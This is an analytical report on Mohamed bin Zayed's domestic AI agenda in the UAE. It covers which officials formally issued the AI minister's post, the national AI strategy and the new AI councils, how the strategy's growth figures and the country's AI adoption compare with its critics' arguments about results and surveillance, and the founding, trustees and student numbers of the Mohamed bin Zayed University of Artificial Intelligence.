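# Mohamed bin Zayed's domestic AI agenda: the AI university, the national strategy and the state's AI bodies

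## Who decides on AI in the UAE, and what Mohamed bin Zayed himself did

Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan is the President of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and the Ruler of Abu Dhabi, the largest of the country's seven emirates. Since 2017 the UAE has appointed a minister for artificial intelligence, adopted a national AI strategy and opened an AI university named after him. In 2026 it set a target of moving half of the federal government's sectors and services to agentic AI, meaning AI that carries out a series of actions by itself, within two years. Formally, these decisions belong to several people, although officials usually present them as the President's vision. The minister's post, the strategy and the agentic AI target all came from Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the Prime Minister and Ruler of Dubai, whom foreign readers easily mistake for the President.

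### The federation and the President's offices

The UAE has a federal government and seven emirates, each with a hereditary ruler who makes law on matters the constitution does not reserve to the federation. The seven rulers form the Federal Supreme Council, which elects one of them President. By custom they choose the Ruler of Abu Dhabi, and the Ruler of Dubai serves as Prime Minister. The Prime Minister chairs the federal Cabinet, which runs the ministries.

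Making a federal law involves several officials and bodies. According to the preamble to the UAE Government's *Federal Law No. (3) of 2024 Regarding the UAE Council for Fatwa* (2024), the chairman of the Presidential Court proposed the law, the Cabinet and the Federal National Council (an advisory assembly) approved it, the Supreme Council ratified it, and the President promulgated it. A decree-law takes fewer steps, and the preamble to one issued by the UAE Government lists only a proposal, the Cabinet's approval and the President's signature. In Abu Dhabi, the Executive Council, the emirate's cabinet, approves a draft and the Ruler issues it.

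Mohamed bin Zayed was Crown Prince of Abu Dhabi from 2004 until May 2022, when his half-brother Sheikh Khalifa bin Zayed died and he succeeded him, first as Ruler and then as President. In 2020 he was also Deputy Supreme Commander of the armed forces and chairman of the Executive Council, according to *Mohamed bin Zayed establishes ATRC's board*, a notice from the state research body ASPIRE. He was therefore still Crown Prince when the UAE got its AI minister in 2017 and when Abu Dhabi founded the AI university in 2019. But Khalifa had largely withdrawn from public life after a stroke in 2014, and most observers already considered Mohamed bin Zayed the country's effective leader.

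### Who issued what

| Date | Act | Level | Formal author | Mohamed bin Zayed's office at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2017 | Post of Minister of State for AI | Federal | Mohammed bin Rashid, in a Cabinet reshuffle | Crown Prince |
| April 2019 | National AI Strategy 2031 | Federal | The Cabinet under Mohammed bin Rashid | Crown Prince |
| September 2019 | Law founding the AI university | Abu Dhabi | Sheikh Khalifa, as Ruler | Crown Prince and chairman of the Executive Council |
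| January 2024 | Law founding the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council (AIATC) | Abu Dhabi | Mohamed bin Zayed, as Ruler | President and Ruler |
| June 2025 | AI system as non-voting adviser to the Cabinet | Federal | Mohammed bin Rashid | President and Ruler |
| April 2026 | Agentic AI target | Federal | Mohammed bin Rashid, "under the directives" of the President | President and Ruler |

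Of the six acts, only the law on AIATC is formally Mohamed bin Zayed's own. He issued it as Ruler of Abu Dhabi, so it binds only that emirate. The Prime Minister announced the federal acts. He also unveiled the Cabinet's AI adviser in September 2026 (Al Amir, 2026, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins*).

The university is the case where the law's formal author is the poorest guide to who was in charge. Khalifa signed Law No. 25 on 8 September 2019, but its preamble, in the Government of Abu Dhabi's *The Official Gazette* (2019), records that he acted on what the Executive Council had considered and approved, and Mohamed bin Zayed chaired that council. Under the same law, the council's chairman appoints the trustees. Mohamed bin Zayed did so on 2 October, in a resolution published in the gazette's next issue, the Government of Abu Dhabi's *الجريدة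 الرسمية* (2019). The resolution opens "We, Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan" and names Sultan Al Jaber as chairman, with six members who include the AI researchers Daniela Rus and Andrew Yao. It is therefore fair to call Mohamed bin Zayed the university's founder in the sense that he was in charge, although Khalifa made the law.

### What "under the directives of the President" proves

When Mohamed bin Zayed legislates for Abu Dhabi, the official wording is that he "has issued a law" in his capacity as Ruler. "Under the directives of" is used for acts that somebody else issues. Early in 2025 Abu Dhabi replaced the university's trustees. The trade newsletter Middle East AI News reported in *MBZUAI board change signals new phase in university's development* that the President's brother Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, as Deputy Ruler, issued the resolution "under the directives of" the President. Tahnoon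 was therefore the legal author, acting under the President's authority. The phrase doesn't show which of them wanted Lisa Su, the chief executive of the chipmaker AMD, on the board.

The agentic AI target offers better evidence. In the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, the Prime Minister himself uses the formula and ties it to the plan's two-year deadline, against which he will judge ministers and directors general. He adds that Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, another of the President's brothers, will oversee the work. A prime minister is unlikely to invent a presidential deadline in public and then put the President's brother in charge of meeting it. It seems safe to conclude that Mohamed bin Zayed approved the target and wanted it met quickly. It is unclear whether he proposed it or chose the figure of 50 per cent. The media office published no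 directive, so its date, wording and scope are unknown, and Mohammed bin Rashid ordered the task force that is to carry out the plan.

Press offices apparently do not add the phrase to every announcement as a courtesy. Two months later Mohammed bin Rashid created a federal AI authority, and the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing "AI" and Data Authority* credits him alone, with no mention of the President. One omission is thin evidence, but it suggests that officials use the phrase somewhat selectively, and that it marks an act the President has lent his name to and can be held politically accountable for.

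A signature is also limited evidence of who decided, because heads of state sign what others have drafted. The proposal for the fatwa council law, for example, came from Mansour, the chairman of the Presidential Court. A signature does establish who is legally responsible. When an act is issued "under the directives of" someone else, that responsibility stays with the person who issued it.

### The minister for artificial intelligence

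Prime Minister Mohammed bin Rashid initially appointed the UAE's AI minister from his own staff. On 19 October 2017 he announced a reshuffle in a series of tweets, as MEED reported in *Sheikh Mohammed announces UAE government reshuffle*. The eight new ministers included Omar Sultan Al Olama, aged 27, as Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence. Al Olama had been deputy director for future development in the Prime Minister's Office and ran the World Government Summit, an annual conference in Dubai. MEED understood that he had also led the drafting of the national AI strategy.

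The UAE Cabinet's official biography, *His Excellency Omar bin Sultan Al Olama*, calls him the world's first AI minister. GovInsider's *UAE appoints Minister for Artificial Intelligence* reported this as fact the day after the appointment. No earlier minister with AI in the title is known, so the claim holds for the title. Canada, for example, named its first only in May 2025. But other governments left AI to ministers for science, industry or digital affairs, so he was not necessarily the only minister handling it in 2017.

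In July 2020 Mohammed bin Rashid's government widened the post to Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence, Digital Economy and Remote Work Applications. In 2023 Al Olama also became director general of the Prime Minister's Office, which probably gave him more day-to-day influence than the ministerial title did. He also holds several posts in Dubai, including chairman of the Dubai Chamber of Digital Economy.

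For most of its existence, the office had a broad remit but few formal powers. The UAE Government's *Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer CAIO* describes the minister's task as improving government performance by investing in AI tools and applying them across sectors, and increasing the digital economy's share of national output. Al Olama also chairs the Artificial Intelligence and Blockchain Council, which proposes policy and brings government bodies together. Neither the office nor the council could make law. The office's official rank is also unclear. In April 2026 the Dubai Media Office referred to a "Ministry" established in 2020, but in June 2026 it referred to an "Office".

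With that June announcement, Mohammed bin Rashid merged the minister's office, the digital government arm of the telecommunications regulator and the UAE Data Office into the Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority, which reports to the Cabinet, and made Al Olama its chairman. The Authority proposes legislation, leads the national AI strategy, runs national data platforms, sets standards for data and AI, and ensures that federal entities comply with them. The compliance role adds most to the minister's power, because he had mostly promoted AI and now has a mandate to check how other parts of government use it.

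Outside government his reach is much less certain. *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, points out that the Data Office had never become fully operational and that the 2021 personal data law still lacked the implementing regulations needed to work in practice. No regulator had a clear mandate to enforce that law against private companies. The firm reports a market expectation that the Authority will take on both jobs, but that expectation does not give it the power to do so.

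Al Olama was still in post in autumn 2026. Al Bayan's *عمر العلماء* (2026) gave his full ministerial title on 8 October, when he told the Dubai newspaper that the UAE would not slow AI down. Six days later, he argued that AI must earn trust before it gets broader decision-making powers, according to Ibrahim's *Omar Al Olama* (2026). But he does not run the government's largest AI programme. Mohammad Al Gergawi, the Minister of Cabinet Affairs, chairs the agentic AI task force, and Mansour bin Zayed oversees it.

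### Abu Dhabi's two councils

Al Olama has no seat on AIATC, the council that makes AI policy in Abu Dhabi. Mohamed bin Zayed founded it by a law of 22 January 2024. According to the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *In his capacity as Ruler of Abu Dhabi, UAE President issues law*, the council develops and implements policies and strategies for research, infrastructure and investment in AI and advanced technology. It is unusual for the same people to write and carry out policy on both research and public investment. The media office did not name a body to which the council reports.

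In a separate resolution Mohamed bin Zayed made Tahnoon chairman and his own eldest son, Crown Prince Khaled bin Mohamed, vice-chairman. The four other founding members were:

- Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who heads the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala
- Jassem Al Zaabi, the chairman of Abu Dhabi's Department of Finance
- Faisal Al Bannai, the secretary general of the Advanced Technology Research Council
- Peng Xiao, the chief executive of G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company

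Tahnoon chairs G42, the emirate's leading AI business, and also heads the council that sets the emirate's AI policy. G42's chief executive sits on the council too.

Mohamed bin Zayed reconstituted the council twice in 2025. The first resolution raised the membership from six to nine. Akin's *UAE President Issues Resolution Reconstituting AIATC* (2025) dates it to 12 February. The resolution brought in Sultan Al Jaber, the federal Minister of Industry; Mohamed Al Suwaidi, the federal Minister of Investment; and Ahmed Al Mazrouei, who chairs the President's Office for Strategic Affairs. The Abu Dhabi Media Office now described the council as "regulating" AI policy as well as developing and implementing it. It had not used the word "regulating" in 2024.

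The second resolution, in October, raised the council's membership to eleven. Middle East AI News' *Two new members added to Abu Dhabi AI and technology council* (2025) identifies the newcomers as Ahmed Al Kuttab, whose department runs the emirate's digital government, and Humaid Abushibs, the president of the UAE Accountability Authority. As the country's chief auditor, Abushibs may bring some scrutiny to the council, or he may find it harder to audit decisions he helped make. By then Al Mubarak was secretary general, according to The National's *President Sheikh Mohamed reconstitutes Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council*.

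The Advanced Technology Research Council (ATRC) funds and runs research. Khalifa created it by Law No. 14 of 20 May 2020 to replace a research authority he had set up seven months earlier. Under the law, published in the Government of Abu Dhabi's *The Official Gazette* (2020), ATRC manages research programmes, awards grants to academic institutions and individuals, sets up laboratories and companies, and exploits the intellectual property that results. Its fields include AI, aerospace, food and pharmaceuticals. ATRC may propose general policy, but the Executive Council must approve it, and ATRC must report to that council every three months on its work and budget.

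ATRC and AIATC share people. Mohamed bin Zayed, then Crown Prince, appointed Khaled to chair ATRC in 2020, and ATRC's website still lists Khaled as chairman. Al Bannai runs ATRC day to day and sits on AIATC.

### Brothers, son and close officials

Members of the President's immediate family hold much of the authority over AI. Tahnoon, who is also National Security Adviser, chairs AIATC, G42 and MGX, an investment company that AIATC announced in 2024. Khaled is vice-chairman of AIATC and chairman of ATRC, and he chairs the Executive Council, to which ATRC and the university answer. The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026) reports that Abu Dhabi signed agreements with OpenAI on government services and education in November 2026, after Khaled met the company's chief executive, Sam Altman.

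Officials close to Mohamed bin Zayed hold many of the other posts, often several at once. Besides his work at Mubadala and AIATC, Al Mubarak chairs the university's trustees, is vice-chairman of MGX, and sits on the boards of ATRC and G42. An AI project in Abu Dhabi could get its policy, money, researchers and contractor from bodies he has a say in.

These appointments are also the best-documented part of Mohamed bin Zayed's personal role. He signed the lists of trustees in 2019 and of ATRC's directors in 2020, and he issued the resolutions that appointed AIATC's members in 2024 and twice in 2025. The evidence that he shaped particular AI policies is much weaker than the evidence that he chose the people who make them.

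He controls the federal side less directly. Mohammed bin Rashid chairs the Cabinet, created the minister's post and the new Authority, and gave the main federal jobs to Al Olama and Al Gergawi. Mansour links the two sides, as he is a deputy prime minister in that Cabinet and heads the President's court. He also chaired a meeting of the Ministerial Council for AI and Development on 9 November 2026, according to Emarat Al Youm's *برئاسة منصور بن زايد.. "الوزاري للذكاء الاصطناعي والتنمية" يستعرض عدداً من البرامج* (2026).

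## What the leadership says AI is for, and what its critics answer

Mohamed bin Zayed's case for AI began as an argument about oil. He has made it piece by piece since 2015, mostly in speeches about education, jobs and national identity, and he added AI late. His official website, mohamedbinzayed.ae, publishes the speeches, and the state news agency WAM sends them to newspapers. Both also publish officials' summaries of what he "highlighted" or "underscored", which are weaker evidence of what he thinks because the officials chose the wording.

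### From the last barrel of oil to AI

In February 2015, while still Crown Prince, Mohamed bin Zayed gave the main speech at the Government Summit in Dubai. According to the text on his website, *Remarks at the 2015 World Government Summit* (2015), he asked his audience to picture the Arabian Peninsula in 50 years, with three times as many people, no rivers and no oil or gas. He said the country should therefore invest in education while it still had money. He asked whether Emiratis would be sad when they loaded the last barrel onto a ship, and answered that if they had invested well, "we will celebrate that moment". His website dates the speech to 13 February, but the World Government Summit's own release, *Government Summit Main Plenary Session* (2015), is dated 9 February.

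He did not mention AI. His examples of a broader economy were nuclear power, an aircraft-parts factory and Dubai's airport, and he wanted schools to keep training people for oil and gas for another 25 years. Taken literally, the prediction was probably too gloomy, since the UAE's proven reserves would last beyond 2065 at recent rates of production. But a lasting fall in demand would hurt the state's income in much the same way, so the argument still works even if the oil doesn't run out.

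The second part of the argument is about people. Only about one in ten UAE residents is a citizen. In 2015 Mohamed bin Zayed described every citizen as a national resource and wanted the country to make more use of women's skills. In his *First Address to the Nation as President* (mohamedbinzayed.ae, 13 July 2022), he named economic diversification and stronger skills in science and technology as priorities, again without mentioning AI. That December he called educated young people "the most important elements of national wealth" and promised to keep attracting talent from abroad (UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *UAE will remain an essential partner and supporter of human progress*, 2022).

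By June 2024, Mohamed bin Zayed was treating AI as a topic in its own right. He told leaders at the G7 summit in Italy that the UAE wanted an "integrated system for artificial intelligence", and he presented AI mainly as a way to solve energy problems (mohamedbinzayed.ae, *Remarks at the G7 Summit*, 2024). He also warned that new technologies could widen the gap between rich and poor nations. Officials reported a more domestic message when he visited the AI university on 31 January 2025. They paraphrased him as stressing the training of national talent and a knowledge economy "with AI at the forefront" (mohamedbinzayed.ae, *UAE President visits Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

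On 28 November 2025 Mohamed bin Zayed attended a session on AI with ministers and company heads. The official account, mohamedbinzayed.ae's *UAE President attends artificial intelligence session alongside ministers, officials* (2025), does not quote him. In a post on X about the session, quoted in Gulf Today's *Investment in tech crucial for UAE's growth* (2025), he wrote of "the responsible use of AI" and its role in sectors essential to the country's development.

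He made a fuller statement three days later, for the UAE's National Day. In mohamedbinzayed.ae's *We encourage our youth to remain at forefront of scientific, technological progress* (2025), he said the UAE was moving fast to lead in science and technology, "with artificial intelligence at the heart of our ambitions". He also discussed Emiratisation (the policy of getting more citizens into work, especially in private companies), protecting Arabic, and raising birth rates, which he treated as a matter of national security. Together these passages give the leadership's case at its strongest. Oil will not support the country forever, and there are too few Emiratis to replace it by numbers alone, so each has to produce more, with better skills and machines. He doesn't explicitly link the small population to AI, but the link follows naturally from the rest.

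Mohamed bin Zayed's National Day statement of 1 December 2026 put AI first among the sectors of the "economy of the future", ahead of renewable energy. In the Arabic text in Emarat Al Youm, he also said that the year's difficulties had made the country more determined to make the future and possess its tools. The English summary in Gulf News' *UAE President* (2026) uses the milder phrase "prepare for what lies ahead". Economic sceptics dispute the more ambitious Arabic claim.

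Mohamed bin Zayed set no targets for AI in his 2024 and 2025 speeches. The targets come from the Prime Minister, although he credited "our President's vision" for the plan to move half of government services to agentic AI, according to the Dubai Media Office.

### The strategy and its AED 335 billion

Mohammed bin Rashid's government announced the National AI Strategy 2031 in October 2017 and presented its main elements in February 2018. The Cabinet adopted it in April 2019 at a meeting he chaired, as Gulf News reported in *Cabinet clears 10-year artificial intelligence strategy*. The text, the UAE government's *UAE National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031*, opens with a foreword by Al Olama and includes three quotations from Mohammed bin Rashid. Mohamed bin Zayed does not appear in it. The eight objectives are to:

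1. build a reputation as a destination for AI
2. make priority industries more competitive by using AI
3. develop a network of AI companies, funders and researchers
4. adopt AI in government services
5. attract and train talent
6. bring leading researchers to work with industry
7. provide the data and infrastructure for testing AI
8. ensure strong governance and effective regulation

The priority sectors are energy, logistics and transport, tourism, healthcare and cybersecurity. The Artificial Intelligence and Blockchain Council was to oversee the work, which the new federal AI authority now leads. The overall aim is less clear. Officials write in some places that the UAE will be "the world leader in AI" by 2031 and in others that it will be "one of the leading nations", which it could achieve while falling far short of the first aim. They add that they do not seek leadership in every technology.

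Al Olama writes in his foreword that the plan could generate up to AED 335 billion (about $91 billion) in extra growth. His team used the national accounts to estimate what existing technology could add in each industry, then summed the gains, "assuming automation happens to the full extent it can", which gave a 26 per cent rise in output. This calculation supports a weaker claim than the foreword makes, because it estimates what the technology of 2018 could have done if every industry had used it fully, without giving a date or predicting what companies would actually do.

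For comparison, the strategy cites a forecast by the consultancy PwC that AI would add AED 353 billion by 2030, and calls the similarity "almost a coincidence". But PwC's figure is 13.6 per cent of the much larger economy it expected in 2030, so as a share of the economy its estimate is only about half the government's.

The strategy's figures on jobs show a difficulty with the leadership's case. About 70 per cent of working Emiratis had public-sector jobs. Automation might affect almost 300,000 jobs in government and administration, around 125,000 of them held by citizens. In a 2016 survey, 54 per cent of Emirati workers named an administrative post as their ideal future role. A state with few citizens has good reason to automate office work, but many of its citizens do that work. The strategy proposes retraining them, which makes its talent objective more important than its place in the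 list suggests.

### Schools and the talent objective

The strategy says the UAE had no strong academic tradition to supply researchers and puts AI experts at 0.2 per cent of the workforce. It sets out plans to train a third of the country's science and engineering graduates in AI, about 2,000 students a year, along with every senior government official. For research, it proposes a "virtual" institute that would link existing centres, and praises Britain's Alan Turing Institute for doing this without the overheads of a new university. Later in 2019, after the Cabinet had adopted the strategy, Abu Dhabi founded a new university. The federal plan and Abu Dhabi's own agenda evidently overlapped but were not identical.

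The school curriculum is the clearest measure the government has carried out for the wider population. AI became a formal subject in public schools in the 2025–26 school year, according to a supportive comment article in The National (2026). It is taught from kindergarten to the final year. On 2 September 2026 the Cabinet extended AI teaching to all schools, as Paul (2026) reported in *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE*. This matters because most pupils in the UAE attend private schools. So far the curriculum is evidence that the government can introduce a subject quickly. It will take years to find out whether it produces people who can build AI systems, because the first pupils to take the whole course will not leave school until the late 2030s.

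### Using AI and producing it

Economic sceptics accept that the UAE uses a lot of AI but doubt that this amounts to an AI economy or a replacement for oil. The national strategy draws the same distinction when it describes moving "from a nation that adopts AI to one that is building and exporting it".

One objection to forecasts such as the AED 335 billion is that what AI could automate is a poor guide to what firms will find worth automating. The economist Daron Acemoglu made this argument in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated that US firms would find only about 5 per cent of tasks worth automating within ten years, which would raise productivity by less than 1 per cent in total. His estimate is probably too low now, because it drew on studies of AI systems from around 2023, which could do far less than today's. But the distinction still applies, and the Emirati calculation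 does not account for it.

Another objection is about labour. The political economist Steffen Hertog (2014) argued in *Arab Gulf States: An Assessment of Nationalisation Policies* that private employers in the region prefer foreign workers, who cost less and have fewer rights, while citizens prefer better-paid state jobs. If he is right, a new industry can grow in Abu Dhabi without many Emiratis learning to run it. Much of the equipment is foreign too. American companies design the most advanced AI chips, which need the US government's permission for export. Abu Dhabi institutions build their own language models, but the emirate turned to OpenAI in November 2026 for government services and education.

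Apart from the training goals, few of the strategy's objectives have numerical targets, and there are none for AI exports, companies or research papers. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, keeps a database of national AI policies. Its entry, *UAE National Strategy for AI* (2025), is marked "No" for whether the strategy has been evaluated. The UAE's own contact point submitted the entry in July 2025, and an OECD analyst updated it that December. The lack of an evaluation doesn't mean the strategy has failed, but it leaves the government without a published assessment to cite in its defence.

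Officials answer critics by pointing to how early the UAE acted. In his National Day statement of December 2025, published by the Dubai Media Office, Mohammed bin Rashid listed the AI minister, the university and chief AI officers across federal bodies. He also wrongly called the UAE the first country to adopt a national AI strategy. Canada announced one in March 2017 and China in July, both before the UAE. He conceded that the country was "still at an early stage of the AI journey". Emirati companies have also started to sell abroad. Al Jundi's *UAE 2026*, an article in the Ministry of Defence's magazine, reports that G42 has agreements to develop AI capacity in Vietnam and plans a supercomputer in India with the AI university.

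The leadership could also cite the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argued in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gain more from spreading a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, through the whole economy than from inventing it first. On this view, heavy use of AI is an economic achievement in itself. But in Ding's account, success depended on training a broad base of engineers who could adapt the technology to ordinary industries, and this was the UAE's weakest area when it wrote its strategy.

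The figures on AI use support the government's case. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimated that 64 per cent of working-age people in the UAE used AI in the second half of 2025, the highest share in the world. Al Jundi cites a later Microsoft report that put the country first again in early 2026. Microsoft has a commercial interest in the UAE's AI sector. It invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, its president took a seat on G42's board, and it sells AI services in the country. It also bases the estimates on activity on its own products, adjusted for differences between countries. Still, it ranked the United States, its home market, only 24th, at 28 per cent, so the ranking doesn't simply favour home markets.

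That American result also supports the sceptics, because the country that makes most of the leading models ranks far down the table for using them. Microsoft's earlier *AI Diffusion Report* (2025) named seven countries with models at or near the frontier, and the UAE was not one of them. The 64 per cent also counts residents of every nationality, and most working-age residents are foreigners, so it shows very little about Emiratis.

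Broader rankings depend on what they count. Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool, which combines measures such as research, investment and talent, ranked the UAE fifth using 2023 data. The UAE was outside the top five in the next edition, in late 2025. Stanford has no obvious stake in the ranking, but users can change how the measures are weighted, and a small country can rise quickly on a few large investments. A high rank is decent evidence of money and effort but weaker evidence of results.

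| Measure | Result for the UAE | Who produced it | Main caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working-age people using AI, second half of 2025 | 64 per cent, first in the world | Microsoft | An investor in G42; counts all residents |
| Global AI Vibrancy Tool, 2023 data | Fifth | Stanford University | Depends on the chosen weights |
| Non-oil share of GDP, 2024 | About 75 per cent | The UAE's federal statistics centre | A government body; does not isolate AI |

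The non-oil share of the economy is the closest measure of the original promise, and it has moved slowly. Mohammed bin Rashid put it at 70 per cent when he called ministers together to plan for life after oil, according to a Gulf News report from about a year after the last-barrel speech, reproduced in EFG Hermes' *Ministerial retreat to focus on an economy beyond oil*. The federal statistics centre's figure for 2024 was about 75 per cent. Khaleej Times reported that the UAE's aim at the 2015 summit was to cut its dependence on oil from 30 per cent to 5 per cent by 2021. If dependence means oil's share of GDP, the country missed that target by about 20 percentage points.

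Even the rise that did occur is hard to credit to AI. Tourism, trade, property and finance make up much of the non-oil economy and were growing long before 2017. Limits on oil production agreed with other exporters also push the non-oil share up. The sceptics therefore have the stronger case on results so far. But they have not shown that the plan cannot work, because AI has only recently come into wide use and its effect on output would take time to appear.

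### Surveillance and unaccountable rule

Political critics worry about what happens if the plan succeeds. Human Rights Watch has argued in its annual *World Report* that the Emirati government uses advanced technology to monitor public spaces, internet activity and people's phones, violating their right to privacy. The UAE allows no political parties and its federal assembly can only advise, so citizens have few ways to find out how the state monitors them or to stop it.

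The best-documented case is that of Ahmed Mansoor, an Emirati human rights activist. In August 2016 he received text messages promising secrets about torture in the country's prisons, and sent them to the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. Bill Marczak and John Scott-Railton (2016) showed in *The Million Dollar Dissident* that the links would have installed spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group on his iPhone, and concluded that the UAE government was probably responsible. The authorities arrested Mansoor in 2017, and a court sentenced him to ten years in prison in 2018. In 2019 the Reuters journalists Christopher Bing and Joel Schectman reported that former American intelligence staff had helped the UAE hack the phones of activists and foreign rivals.

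The British scholar Matthew Hedges argues in *Reinventing the Sheikhdom* (2021) that Mohamed bin Zayed has concentrated control in a small circle of relatives and trusted officials, and that this circle matters more than the formal institutions. Hedges has personal reasons to be critical, because the UAE imprisoned him in 2018 during his doctoral research, convicted him of spying, which he denies, and then pardoned him. But the overlapping posts in the AI councils fit his description well.

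Most of this evidence concerns hacking and personal rule, and AI was not essential to either. The critics' case also depends on the claim that AI makes surveillance easier. A security service can collect far more messages and video than its staff can review, and AI removes much of that limit. The UAE already uses AI this way in public places through Oyoon, a programme Dubai Police launched in 2018 that connects cameras to facial recognition software. The police present it as a way to catch wanted criminals, and it may well do that, but it can also find a dissident in a crowd. Outsiders cannot independently check how often anyone uses it that way.

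On hacking, the government has defended its right to protect itself. After the Reuters investigation, Anwar Gargash, then a minister of state for foreign affairs, said that the UAE had a "cyber capability" but did not target friendly countries or American citizens, and he did not mention Emirati activists.

The UAE government's reply to its critics on AI is *The UAE Charter for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, issued in 2024. Its twelve principles include safety, fairness, privacy, transparency, human oversight and accountability. Under the charter, the privacy of community members "remains a top priority", and people should be able to correct errors and biases in AI systems. These commitments directly address many of the critics' concerns, and officials who ignore them now contradict government policy.

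The charter is, however, a weak limit on surveillance. It provides no regulator, penalties or way for a person to complain, and leaves anything binding to existing law. The 2021 personal data law exempts government bodies that handle personal data, as well as data held by the security and judicial authorities, so even full enforcement against companies would not bring the police or the intelligence services under the law. Ending the exemptions, or giving a regulator power over those services, would answer the critics far better than another set of principles.

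The leadership and its critics also see the government's interest in "values" differently. At the November 2025 session, officials presented a Large Language Model Alignment Index, which assesses how well AI models fit Emirati values and how accurate their answers are. Mohamed bin Zayed, who told the country a few days later that a nation without identity "has neither a present nor a future", sees this as cultural protection, and he has reason to be concerned about models trained mostly on English text. But criticism of the rulers can lead to prison in the UAE, so a test of Emirati values could also reward models that avoid such criticism. Publishing the test questions would help show whether the index measures cultural fit or avoidance of criticism.

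## The AI university: does it build national capability?

The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) is a public research university in Masdar City, a district on the edge of Abu Dhabi. In late 2026 it had about 900 students, most of them foreign and most working towards a master's or doctorate. The leadership's case for AI depends on having people who can build AI systems and who stay in the country, and no other institution in the UAE has supplying them as its main job.

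### How Abu Dhabi set it up

Law No. 25 of 2019 made the university a separate legal body under Abu Dhabi's Executive Council. The Abu Dhabi government's published text of the law lists the university's tasks, which include research, partnerships, consulting, publishing and earning money from intellectual property. The list doesn't include training Emiratis, although officials now describe that as one of the university's main purposes.

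Abu Dhabi announced the university on 16 October 2019 in a press release, PR Newswire's *Abu Dhabi Announces the Establishment of the World's First Graduate Level AI* (2019). It would offer only master's degrees and doctorates, in machine learning, computer vision (software that interprets images) and natural language processing (software that handles human language). Every student would receive a full scholarship, a monthly allowance, health insurance and housing. Times Higher Education's *UAE claims world first with AI-focused university* (2019) reported the "world first" as a claim. It is probably true, because it is so narrow.

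Sultan Al Jaber, then a minister of state, chaired the trustees. Sir Michael Brady, an emeritus professor of oncological imaging at Oxford, served as interim president. Eric Xing, a machine learning researcher from Carnegie Mellon University in the United States, took over in January 2021, when the first students started classes, and still held the post in 2026.

Abu Dhabi does not publish the university's budget. By law, the head of the university drafts it, the trustees approve the draft, and the Executive Council gives final approval. Most of the money presumably comes from the annual government grant. The university may also charge fees, accept donations, borrow and own companies. The trustees appoint an outside auditor, but the law does not require them to publish the accounts. MBZUAI's fact book for 2022–23 records AED 30 million (about $8 million) in signed external funding agreements,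 one of the few sums made public. The government pays full scholarships for all students except those on the applied master's degree, a university official told Emarat Al Youm in November 2026, and student projects can get between AED 20,000 and AED 200,000. Without a total, outsiders cannot work out what each graduate costs, or whether the same money would have trained more Emiratis at universities abroad.

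### The 2025 change of trustees

In February 2025 Sheikh Tahnoon issued a resolution, "under the directives of" the President, that replaced most of the board. The 2019 law gives this power to the chairman of the Executive Council, by then Sheikh Khaled. MBZUAI's announcement, *Tahnoon bin Zayed issues resolution to reconstitute Board of Trustees* (2025), does not explain why Sheikh Tahnoon issued it instead. Abu Dhabi may have changed the law in the meantime.

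Khaldoon Al Mubarak of Mubadala replaced Al Jaber as chairman. Brady left, as did Anil Jain of Michigan State University and Kai-Fu Lee, a computer scientist turned investor based in Beijing. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, another founding trustee, had already left by April 2024. The newcomers included Lisa Su of AMD, the head of Abu Dhabi's finance department, the secretary general of the Executive Council and G42's chief lawyer. Working academics held four of the seven seats in 2019 but only two of the nine in 2025, which belonged to Daniela Rus of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Xing, who runs the university.

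Middle East AI News pointed out that four of the nine also sat on the five-member board of MGX, the state-backed AI investor. The fifth member was MGX's chairman, Tahnoon, who had issued the resolution.

Middle East AI News interpreted the change as a sign that Abu Dhabi's leaders now saw the university as central to their investment plans. There is a good case for the arrangement, because trustees who control budgets and run large companies can find money for laboratories and jobs for graduates, which a board of distant professors could not. Rawdha AlMeraikhi, the official who described the scholarships, told Aletihad (2026) that MBZUAI was "not just a university; it's a national asset".

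The less favourable reading is that the board became less independent when it lost outside scholars with a vote, who could object to a weak research plan without risking a job in Abu Dhabi. Several of the trustees, who approve the university's research policy, now have a commercial interest in what it studies. G42 launches AI models jointly with the university, and AMD sells the kind of chips that such models need. The board was never independent of the state, however. Under the 2019 law it has to follow the policy of the emirate and the country, and the Executive Council must approve its internal rules on money and staff. In February 2026 the university announced an Academic Advisory Board of international scientists, which may restore some of the expertise, but the trustees still take the decisions.

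### Students, and how many of them are Emirati

The university enrolled 403 new students in August 2025, including its first 115 undergraduates, according to MBZUAI's *Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence welcomes 400+ students* (2025). It received more than 8,000 applications and reported an acceptance rate of 5 per cent, which is the number who enrolled divided by the number who applied. Universities normally count offers, some of which applicants turn down, so the usual measure would be higher. Free tuition also draws applicants. Even so, twenty applicants for each place is a lot for a university that had been teaching for less than five years.

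A year later MBZUAI (2026) reported another intake of more than 400, which took the total above 900. It also reported 140 academic staff. The first three rows below come from factsheets by MBZUAI (2024), MBZUAI (2025) and, for November, MBZUAI (2025). AlMeraikhi gave the student figures in the last row to Emarat Al Youm.

| Date | Students | Emirati share | Emirati students, roughly | Academic staff |
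|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 272 | 19 per cent | 52 | More than 60 |
| March 2025 | 365 | 18 per cent | 65 | More than 80 |
| November 2025 | More than 650 | 17 per cent | 110 | 128 |
| November 2026 | 906 | 20 per cent | 180 | 140 (August) |

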